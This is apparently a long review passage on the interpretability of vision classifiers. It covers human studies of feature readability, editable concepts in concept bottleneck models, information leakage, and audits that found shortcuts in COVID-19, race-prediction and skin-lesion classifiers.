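The table gives the median scores, the average confidence, and two other measures from a shorter report on the same experiment by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* The last column shows how often a model agreed with people about which of three pictures of everyday objects was the odd one out. Guessing would give 33%.

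| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84% | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2% | 50.7% |
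| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80% | 40.8% |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The gaps in plausibility were small in absolute terms, but individual scores ranged only from 0.13 to 0.35, and mismatched descriptions and images averaged 0.19. Training with captions made no consistent difference. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from images with text, but CLIP did much better at pointing.

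Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which work well but people cannot easily understand. This would be a version of Boge's Actually Smart Hans problem. However, a low score is weak evidence of such features. A feature may also be hard to recognise because it mixes several things or because the nine photographs illustrate it badly.

### What readable models have in common

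ImageNet accuracy and pointing scores correlated at −0.48, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy at dividing a scene into objects and at telling which patches belong to the same object did not predict readability either. Colin and colleagues conclude that readability is largely independent of performance, with no tradeoff between them.

Six models are too few to support the second half of that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval around −0.48 runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong tradeoff. The paper also labels its figures as rank correlations, but they match the published scores only when calculated as ordinary correlations. The rank correlation between accuracy and pointing is about −0.75. The results are still evidence against the hope that more accurate models will automatically be easier to interpret. DINOv2 was five points more accurate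 than ViT-B, but people did 15 points worse at pointing to its features.

The best predictor was how focal a model's features were, meaning how concentrated each heatmap was in a small area. The measure is 1 if all the activation falls on one pixel and 0 if it is spread evenly. On a 100-pixel heatmap, activation split equally among 4 pixels gives 0.89, and among 64 pixels gives 0.22. Across the six models, the average of this measure correlated at 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A plausible reason is that a small bright area gives people something definite to look at, such as an ear, while with a large one they have to work out what its parts have in common.

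Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar link among single units in their nine models and found no reliable one. Both results could be right, because a pattern across the averages of six models may not hold for individual features within a model. A more direct comparison is between DINOv2 and DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features. People scored almost nine points higher on DINOv3. But other things may have changed between the two versions, so a fairer test would be to train the same model with and without that part of the objective.

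Readable models also tended to agree with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlation between the odd-one-out results in the table and the pointing results was 0.84. Agreement about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict readability. This fits the idea that people recognise a feature more easily if the model groups things roughly as they do, such as huskies with malamutes rather than with flutes. The evidence is weaker than for focal features, because the correlation on a second set of broad judgements was 0.71 and not significant. The first correlation also falls to 0.77 when calculated by rank, which is not significant with only six models.

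The researchers compared nine properties of the models with three measures of readability, which makes 27 correlations. Only the correlation between focal features and plausibility remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The two properties may also vary together across these six models. If so, the experiment cannot show which of them matters.

### Confidence without understanding

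People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last for pointing and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Average confidence varied little between models, from 3.38 to 3.68, so DINOv2's first place matters less than the weak relationship between confidence and understanding. Across models, confidence had a correlation of 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations.

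A correct name can also lead people to overestimate how well they understand a feature. In the small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, most participants named the latents for branches and water correctly, but they found it harder to predict how active each would be in different parts of new images. The correlation between their predictions and the real activations averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and varied considerably from person to person. A language model working from captions reached 0.66 and 0.88. Someone who disputes a picture's classification because the network relied on a "water" latent cannot tell from the name alone whether that latent was active on that picture.

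### Heatmaps, labels and the choice of participants

The pointing scores assume that the heatmap of the new photograph is correct. Colin and colleagues made their heatmaps with a method called RISE, then rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from another method, HSIC. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The description results were more robust. ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models when the researchers used whole photographs instead of crops, and when any of six other models replaced CLIP as the scorer.

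Participants might also do quite well at the pointing task without learning what a latent stands for. The latents were important for the predicted label, so many of them were probably active on the main object, and a participant could always click there. Asking some people to click without seeing any examples would show how well people do without them. In the experiment with covered squares, the same kind of control showed that people could reach 60% unaided.

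The choice of layer and images probably favoured the supervised models. Training ties a supervised model's last representation closely to its labels, which people chose, and neural collapse is the extreme case of this. The SAEs, the test photographs and the measure of importance all came from ImageNet, whose categories are mostly familiar things. Part of ViT-B's advantage may therefore come from testing it close to the labels, and earlier layers or less familiar images might give a different order. The SAE for ViT-B also reconstructed only 72% of the variation in its activations, against 80% to 90% for SigLIP and the two DINO models, so more of what ViT-B represents went untested. Unstable latents are a smaller concern, because keeping only those that reappeared in a second SAE changed no model's pointing score by more than 3.3 points and left both supervised models ahead.

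The participants were members of the public recruited online, which is reasonable for concepts such as dogs and traffic lights. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that crowd workers mislabelled about 13% of images even for concepts as plain as "lizard", and they suggest that specialised concepts may need expert raters. Borowski and colleagues tested experts in neural networks rather than in the subjects of the pictures, so their result does not show that subject expertise is irrelevant. A dermatologist might immediately recognise a feature in a skin-cancer classifier that a crowd worker or the patient might see only as a brown smudge.

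## Experiments on whether people can correct a classifier through its concepts

A dermatologist using a skin-cancer classifier may notice that it has misjudged a feature she recognises. With most networks, she could only disregard the label. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, would let her correct the feature and see whether the label changes. A CBM has named concepts built in, and people usually choose them before training, whereas researchers use concept vectors to look for named concepts in a finished network.

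### How an edit changes the label

A CBM consists of a concept encoder $g$, which turns an input $x$ into a list of concept values, and a label predictor $f$, which turns that list into a label. Its output is $f(g(x))$. If a user overwrites some of the values, producing the list $\tilde{c}$, the model outputs $f(\tilde{c})$ instead. Developers can train the two parts separately, with $f$ learning from the true concept values, or jointly, in which case $g$ can learn values that help $f$ predict the label.

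Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a CBM that distinguishes two species of sparrow, Le Conte's and Savannah. It has six concepts, each with a value between −1 (absent) and 1 (present). Its label predictor is a logistic regression:

$$z = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the value of concept $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $p$ is the probability that the bird is a Savannah sparrow. The CBM predicts "Savannah" if $p$ is at least 0.5. The screen shows a box for each concept, which is blue if the encoder detected the concept and grey if not. Clicking a blue box sets the concept's value to −1, clicking a grey one sets it to 1, and a second click restores the original value.

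The weights and values below are made up. The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, but the encoder has missed its striped chest.

| Concept | Weight | Value | Contribution to $z$ | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm-coloured eyebrow | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| warm-coloured chest | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| plain sides | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| crested head | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
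| white throat | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| striped chest | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| total | | | −0.9 | 1.5 |

Before the edit, $p$ is 0.29 and the label is "Le Conte's". Switching on "striped chest" raises $p$ to 0.82 and changes the label to "Savannah". Not every true correction changes the label. If the bird also had a crest and the user switched on only "crested head", $z$ would rise to −0.2 and $p$ to 0.45, so the label would stay wrong.

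The boxes also don't show how strongly the encoder detected each concept. If the eyebrow's value were 0.1 instead of 0.6 and the striped chest's were −0.2 instead of −0.6, the same boxes would be blue, but $z$ would be 0.2 and the label would be "Savannah". Bogani and colleagues warned participants that the same combination of boxes could lead to different labels.

### What people did with editable concepts

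Bogani and colleagues ran two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, participants classified the sparrows, and in the other they judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The CBM had labelled eight of the ten correctly. The table shows how often participants were right with each kind of support.

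| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| the CBM's label | 81% | 79% |
| label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Copying the CBM's predictions would have scored 80%. On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none but did not differ significantly from one another. On birds, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, and neither was significantly better than the label alone. These averages show that a CBM can help people classify, but not that editing the concepts helps more than just seeing them.

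The CBM's mistakes are a more direct test of whether people can correct it. On emails that the CBM got wrong, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. Reading the concepts seems to have helped people resist a wrong label, but participants who could edit the concepts were not significantly better than the label-only group. On bird photographs that the CBM got wrong, no groups differed significantly. The benefit on birds came from photographs that the CBM had labelled correctly, where participants were right 74% of the time without support and about 90% with concepts.

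People tended to edit the concepts whose values were wrong. On birds, they edited 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones, and on emails, 22% and 9%. Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing helped less on emails because the concepts were vaguer. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the bird labels but only 74% of the email labels.

The label predictors' accuracy suggests another reason. Using the annotated concept values instead of the encoder's raised the bird predictor's accuracy on the 59 test photographs from 81% to 100%, but raised the email predictor's accuracy only from 92% to about 93%. So even perfect editing would have corrected very few of the CBM's labels on emails.

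### The people who never edited

About a third of the participants who could edit never did (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on birds). Excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy on birds from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79%. This is the best result for editing, but it compares a self-selected part of one group with the whole of another. People who chose to edit may have been more careful to begin with.

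Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails. Their full results weaken this argument, because the two studies differ less than it implies. When they left out the non-editors, the editing group's odds of a right answer, relative to no support, rose from 1.65 to 2.04 on emails (a 24% increase) and from 1.98 to 2.69 on birds (a 36% increase).

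The non-editors' scores also suggest self-selection. The group averages imply that non-editors were right about 77% of the time on birds, while participants with fixed concepts, who saw the same boxes, averaged 82%. The non-editors were therefore probably less careful or less skilled. It is fairer to compare everyone who could edit with everyone who could not, and on birds the average accuracy of those who could edit was about one percentage point higher. If that whole gain came from the 65% who edited, editing raised their accuracy by about 1.5 points, which is too little for a study of this size to detect reliably.

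Uneven exclusions also complicate the comparison with the no-support group. The bird study excluded 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 of them from the no-support group and only 9 from the editing group. Those who remained in the no-support group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the CBM look less helpful than it was.

Editing concepts may also help people accept correct labels. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, wrongly detected concepts seemed to make participants who could not edit them more likely to reject a correct label. Participants who could edit them showed no such tendency, perhaps because they could reject a concept without rejecting the label.

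### Doctors and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested CBMs in which each concept had a slider that users could set to absent, present or a value in between. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, on which the CBM was 70% accurate. In a separate study, 104 lay participants played Blackjack with advice from a CBM whose concepts included the total of the player's cards.

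Seeing the concepts made the card players significantly more accurate than seeing only the suggested move, but editing them did not significantly improve accuracy in either study. The seven doctors who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not. With so few doctors, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

Furby and colleagues also report that editing led people to agree with the CBM more often. Players agreed with at least one of its suggestions, given before or after an edit, on 86.7% of the moves for which they made edits and 77.1% of the others. However, every edit gave them another chance to agree. On the moves with edits, players agreed with the CBM's initial suggestion 76.7% of the time and with its final one 83.3% of the time. Some of them may have moved the sliders until the CBM suggested what they already wanted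 to do.

The doctors showed the opposite pattern, agreeing with the CBM on 78.1% of the images for which they made edits and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped the doctors match their trust to the CBM's accuracy. The doctors may also have edited mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

The doctors' edits left the concept values at least as accurate as before, but the CBM's diagnoses did not generally improve. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the CBMs often did not weigh concepts as people do. In the sparrow example, someone who considers a crest decisive could switch on "crested head", but its weight would still be 0.5. Edits did help one version of the Blackjack CBM, which the researchers had made less accurate by training it on some cards with a different design.

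### What else a concept's value may carry

Editing makes sense only if a concept's value means what its name suggests. Leakage occurs when the value also carries other information. Suppose two equally common species both have white throats, but a jointly trained encoder gives "white throat" a value of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. Having a white throat doesn't distinguish the species, but a label predictor could separate them perfectly by checking whether the value is above 0.75, even though a user would see a blue box in both cases.

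In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) defines this as task leakage:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $\hat{C}_i$ is the encoder's value for concept $i$, $C_i$ is the true value and $Y$ is the label. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the white-throat example, the encoder's value has 1 bit of mutual information with the label, and the true value has 0. Inter-concept leakage occurs when a value carries extra information about another concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) proposes a score for each type of leakage.

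*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage using datasets whose concepts contained no information about the label. A CBM that passed on continuous concept values was still highly accurate. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the concept labels among the training images so they no longer match. It also reports strong leakage in the label-free CBM, a popular type that needs no concept labels from people.

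Rounding is not a complete solution. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that a modest number of random, meaningless on-off concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images. Ten such concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code.

With continuous values and a long concept list, the concepts' names can become almost irrelevant. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that a linear label predictor can be accurate even if the encoder's concept weights are random. Suppose a network has two features, $a$ and $b$, and the CBM defines "red" as $a+b$ and "furry" as $a-b$. Half the sum of the two concepts is $a$ and half their difference is $b$, so the label predictor can do anything a classifier using $a$ and $b$ directly could do, and its accuracy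 would be no evidence that "red" tracks redness.

### The case for allowing leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing it makes CBMs impractical, because real concept lists are usually incomplete and a CBM without leakage cannot use anything missing from its list. One supporting experiment used 200 bird species and only 22 of the 112 annotated concepts. A CBM designed to limit leakage was 48% accurate. One with 500 additional unnamed activations was 73% accurate and recognised the 22 named concepts almost as well.

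Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky CBMs stop responding to edits, and proposes adding a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

This is the average error in the label when the true values $c$ replace all the encoder's concept values. Minimising it encourages the label predictor to use the values a user can edit and rely on the unnamed activations for the rest. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the information missing from the concept list without mixing it into the editable values. With the extra term, several leaky CBMs that had ignored edits became more accurate as simulated users corrected more concepts.

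Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky CBM with 500 unnamed activations shared 4.3 of the five with the CBM designed to limit leakage, while two training runs of the CBM designed to limit leakage shared 4.5.

This is a good argument against requiring zero leakage. If the list is incomplete, a CBM without leakage also gives an incomplete account of the bird, and in this experiment it was wrong far more often. But comparing the five largest weights doesn't show the combined effect of 500 unnamed activations, which probably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. If such activations contributed −2 to $z$ in the sparrow example, switching on "striped chest" would raise $z$ only from −2.9 to −0.5. The label would stay "Le Conte's", and the user couldn't tell why from the screen.

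The unnamed part could also contain a shortcut, such as snow in a classifier of dog breeds. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem for neural networks in general. They still matter to a user who wants to correct the model, because no box would let the user remove snow's influence.

### Missing and machine-made concepts

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data to measure the effects of missing concepts and leakage. In one benchmark, classifiers sort pictures of fictional robots into two types defined by a known rule about their body parts. The researchers trained CBMs with different concept lists and simulated a user who corrected every concept perfectly. For comparison, an ordinary network without concepts was 88% accurate.

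| Concepts | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| those people would list from the training robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| the same list, with labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| a list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

With the right list of concepts, the corrected CBM was more accurate than the ordinary network. The list in the second row was incomplete because the training robots had only six of the ten foot shapes. In the test set, 40% of the robots had one of the other four. Even with every concept corrected, the CBM classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest, because no correction could supply the missing concept.

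With machine-made concepts or labels, correcting concepts to their true values made the CBM less accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to leakage by replacing each concept value with the CBM's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. Although this fixed no errors, it lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the CBM must have relied on information that rounding removed. They saw the same drop on two real datasets. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, lost almost no accuracy when corrected but did not improve.

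Which concepts a person judges correctly can matter more than how many. A simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly, but the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model did worse because its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees. That concept needed correcting most often, since the encoder detected knees no better than chance.

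Corrections were more useful in another benchmark, in which CBMs checked whether completed Sudoku boards were valid. The 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block was correct, so together they determined whether the board was valid. The CBM passed uncertain boards to a simulated person. Without help, it could decide 59% of the boards on blurry images while meeting a target of 99% accuracy. That share rose to 71% when the person checked up to three concepts on each uncertain board, and to 89% when the person checked all the concepts.

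Some newer designs take their concepts from an existing model instead of a list written by people. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations, names each latent with whichever of 20,000 common words best matches its direction, and trains a linear classifier on the latents. In one example, "colourful", "spheres" and "fence" led to the label "ball pit". The names may not fit, however. In a user study, people found the images that activated a latent less consistent when its direction was a poor match for its name. Rao and colleagues infer that some latents don't correspond to any consistent human concept. Someone who edited such a latent because of its name would not make the correction they intended.

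Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the list of concepts with sentences. A vision-language model describes the image, software removes any class names, and a text classifier predicts the label from the description alone. In principle, a user could add anything that can be put into words. To test the effect of such edits, the researchers inserted a phrase typical of the correct class into descriptions from the 20 classes with the most errors, which raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. But no users took part, and the researchers used the correct label to choose the phrase, whether or not the phrase fitted the image. The test shows that edited descriptions can change the predicted label, but not that users could find the right edit without knowing the answer.

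### Correcting one label or changing the list

Editing the concept values for one photograph of a sparrow doesn't change the encoder or the weights, so the CBM is likely to repeat its mistake on the next similar photograph. A lasting correction would require changing the list of concepts, the encoder or the weights. Participants in the studies by Bogani and colleagues and Furby and colleagues could only edit concept values for individual cases.

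In the email study, the CBM had no concept for a suspicious sender's address, which is a strong sign of fraud. Bogani and colleagues therefore removed the addresses so that participants could not classify the emails by a cue that the CBM lacked. This made the test of the concepts fairer, but someone who spotted a strange address in a real inbox would have had no concept to select for it.

There is less evidence on whether people can improve the list of concepts. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants chose concepts to delete from a model after the data had changed. This worked better than random deletion and only slightly worse than retraining the model on new data. OpenCBM, which Cagliyan and colleagues discuss, also lets users add or replace concepts after training. Adding a useful concept is probably harder than deleting a bad one, because the user has to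 notice that it's missing from the list.

Changing a CBM's weights can do harm that appears only after people correct its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tried a rule that a developer might plausibly impose, which prevented "has knees" from counting against one type of robot. The CBM became more accurate before corrections, because it no longer relied on a concept that its encoder could not detect. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight without the rule, and the CBM without the rule ended up more accurate.

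## Audits and public disputes over classifiers in use

The classifiers that patients and users encounter rarely have editable concepts. Someone who suspects an ordinary network of relying on the wrong thing has to look inside it, test it on new data, compare its errors between groups, alter its inputs or, in some cases, read its list of labels. Investigators have tried all of these methods, though many of the networks they studied were research models rather than products people depended on.

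### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and concluded that these had largely learned to recognise each image's source. Their first training set combined 408 images from a COVID-19 repository, most of them positive, with 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital, so almost anything that distinguished the two sources would also predict the label.

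A test on images from other hospitals gave the first sign of a problem. DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.99 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from elsewhere, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Training on hospitals from one region did not help, and the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The positive and negative images still came from separate collections. The X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back in 58% of the positive images, compared with 5% of the negative ones. Staff often use this view for people too ill to stand.

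To find the cause, the researchers then used heatmaps, which highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. A second type of network, trained to make negative images look positive, clouded the lungs as a radiologist would expect, but also changed the letters and borders. To check that the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between images. In one positive image, this lowered the log odds of COVID-19 from 10.00 to 4.37, much more than swapping random patches did. The odds fell by a factor of almost 280, but the probability was still about 98.8%, so the letters must have been only one of several features behind the prediction.

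A shortcut can also work at a new hospital. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that relies on a patient's sex will do better than chance at both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore argue that outside tests are not enough, and want developers to publish more about how each image was made.

According to a 2021 article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, at least one of the original models, COVID-Net, was in several hospitals. It was unclear whether staff used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used such models clinically, partly because they had a laboratory test.

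### Recorded race, with no visible basis

In the COVID-19 case, inspection found a cause that people could see once it was pointed out. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found no such cause in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained research models to predict patients' self-reported race, which they define as a social, political and legal construct. The models reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including X-rays from datasets not used in training, although radiologists generally believe the task is close to impossible. The researchers then tested possible explanations one at a time.

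| Possible basis | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| body size | body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| disease | diagnostic labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| breast density and age | these two alone (mammograms gave 0.81) | 0.61 |
| a combination | age, sex, disease and body size | up to 0.65 |
| bone density | X-rays without this information, Black patients | 0.95–0.96 |
| the regions in the heatmaps | images with these regions covered | at least 0.67 |
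| fine detail | blurred images | 0.64–0.72 |

The first four rows show that these factors could not account for the result, even together. The other rows show that the models still did better than chance after losing each kind of information. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole, and they did better than chance even with images of 4 × 4 pixels. Heatmaps are of little help when the signal is this spread out.

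The case resembles Boge's Actually Smart Hans problem, in which a model succeeds reliably through a feature nobody can name, but later research gives more ordinary explanations for at least part of the result. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites findings that the distribution of grey levels alone is enough to identify race and that the patient's position contributes a lot. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced most of the signal to sources outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. Networks could still predict race after the researchers removed the heart from the images, but did worse on images cropped tightly around it. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports predictions of race that were much less accurate, carried over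 poorly to other institutions and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups.

*RadDiff* (2026) describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. The paper applies this method to images that a classifier had confidently labelled "White" or "Asian", and concludes that the classifier relied mostly on non-biological cues. Confirming this would require altering those cues in the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters.

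Researchers disagree about whether networks trained to detect disease use race. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes MIT research suggesting that such networks use race, gender and age as shortcuts. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* reports that diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, and infers that they learned little or no racial shortcut. These findings could both be partly right. The comparison shows that medical training added little information about race, but a diagnosis could still depend on information that was already there.

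Researchers can find unequal errors without resolving this question. Gichoya and colleagues describe earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who compared error rates and found that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black patients as healthy more often than White patients, and women more often than men. The RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) also reports that a chest X-ray model performed unevenly, and that the features it used to detect disease differed between groups.

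*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models and attributed the differences to the use of one decision threshold for all groups. For example, a network might score healthy patients in one group between 0.1 and 0.3 and ill patients between 0.5 and 0.7, while every score in a second group is 0.2 higher. The network ranks patients perfectly within each group, but a threshold of 0.4 would make no mistakes in the first group and label some healthy people in the second as ill. An auditor could discover this from the scores without knowing which feature raised them.

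### Skin-lesion classifiers and two phone apps

The audit closest to products in use is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues. It covers five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless marks that resemble it. Two were publicly available smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The other three were an academic classifier called ModelDerm, a reproduction of another called DeepDerm, and a copy of a competition winner. According to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), regulators later approved a newer version of ModelDerm for use in Europe.

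In ordinary testing, all five classifiers performed poorly on the only dataset certain not to overlap with their training data. To find out why, the researchers trained a generator for each classifier to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. They designed the training so that the generator changed only what moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. For thousands of images, two dermatologists, who did not know which version was which, picked the one that looked more like melanoma and noted every difference.

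The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also consider. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and an overall pink tint. The researchers confirmed the effect of the tint by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs. DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma rated them as more malignant, so the same change in lighting could shift the two classifiers' predictions in opposite directions. Scanoma misclassified one harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

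Darker surrounding skin made all five classifiers more likely to predict melanoma from ordinary photographs. The effect was strongest in the competition model, which had trained only on light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the generator had changed skin tone or lighting, because the two look alike in its images. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, since cameras often reproduce light skin more accurately.

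This method describes the learned category in words that doctors use, which heatmaps would struggle to do for tints and textures. It can miss changes that are too subtle for a dermatologist to notice but could still strongly affect the label. It can also miss changes because the team discarded generated images with visible flaws. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most often, but some of the other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with doctors did not guarantee accuracy.

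The audit ends with a warning to users that advertised accuracy may not hold under different lighting, and a recommendation that regulators check whether the test data match the conditions of use. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) quotes the view that such audits would give developers a chance to correct the problem. Some developers had declined to share their models, so the audit could not include those classifiers.

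### Searching a network's units for faults

The generator in the skin audit needed access to each classifier's weights, but the audit did not examine individual units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does. It collects the images that most strongly activate each unit, crops them to the relevant part, and uses a model such as CLIP to turn them into a single vector per unit. A user can then search the units by typing a phrase. The method also estimates how much each unit contributes to each label.

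They tried it on a research classifier for melanoma, using a list of medical signs and a list of faults reported in earlier studies. They found units for red skin, blue plasters and the scale bar of a ruler. The network relied heavily on red skin and plasters for the label "other", meaning not melanoma, and slightly more on rulers for "melanoma". A ruler is a plausible shortcut because doctors may be more likely to measure a suspicious-looking lesion.

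The researchers compared two repairs. One removed 40 of the 512 units in the layer below the scores. The other retrained the network after deleting images with the faults and pasting artificial faults onto the rest at random, so that the faults no longer predicted the label. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean images. But when the researchers added a red tint to the test images, the network with units removed still lost over 20% of its accuracy on lesions that were not melanoma. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the tint.

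That failure probably means other units carried the same information, as with the redundant routes in circuits. The direction of the error is odd, because a network that treats red skin as evidence against melanoma should not do worse on harmless lesions when they turn redder. The artificial tint may have affected the network differently from naturally red skin. If so, "red skin" was an incomplete description of what the network had learned.

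Dreyer and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a public research model. Some units that mattered for the label "ox" matched none of the phrases on their list, so they looked at the images that activated these units. One unit responded to Indian people, another to palm trees and a third to watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. The network had thus learned a category of people that none of its labels named, and the unit for it also contributed to "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw".

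To see whether this affected the output, they generated pictures without an ox. Pictures showing an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart alone almost always got a lower "ox" score than real oxen, but when all three appeared together, "ox" was among the network's top five labels more than half the time. In a further audit, all 26 labels examined relied to some extent on background or irrelevant features. For example, a unit for dark-skinned people contributed to "steel drum".

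### An attention head that reads the corner

Finding a suspicious component is weaker evidence when removing it makes no difference. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched the 144 attention heads of a ViT-B for ones that concentrate on a small area, and one stood out. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, this head attended at least twice as strongly to the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, as to the centre. When the researchers painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those images and hardly changed in the others.

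They then removed the head from a publicly shared classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays. This changed the label for 4.9% of the images in which the head had attended to the corner and 5.2% of the rest. Removing two more heads raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the classifier stores the information in so many places that removing three heads cannot erase it, and that tests of its output cannot detect the danger.

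The results are equally consistent with redundancy and with a simpler explanation, that the classifier does not use the text. The head already existed in a network trained only on everyday photographs, so it could be a general detector of sharp contrast that happens to respond to printed letters. The two additional heads had focused attention, but nobody showed that they detect text. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test. The researchers had the edited images but reported only the effect on the head's attention.

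### Sparse autoencoders in recent audits

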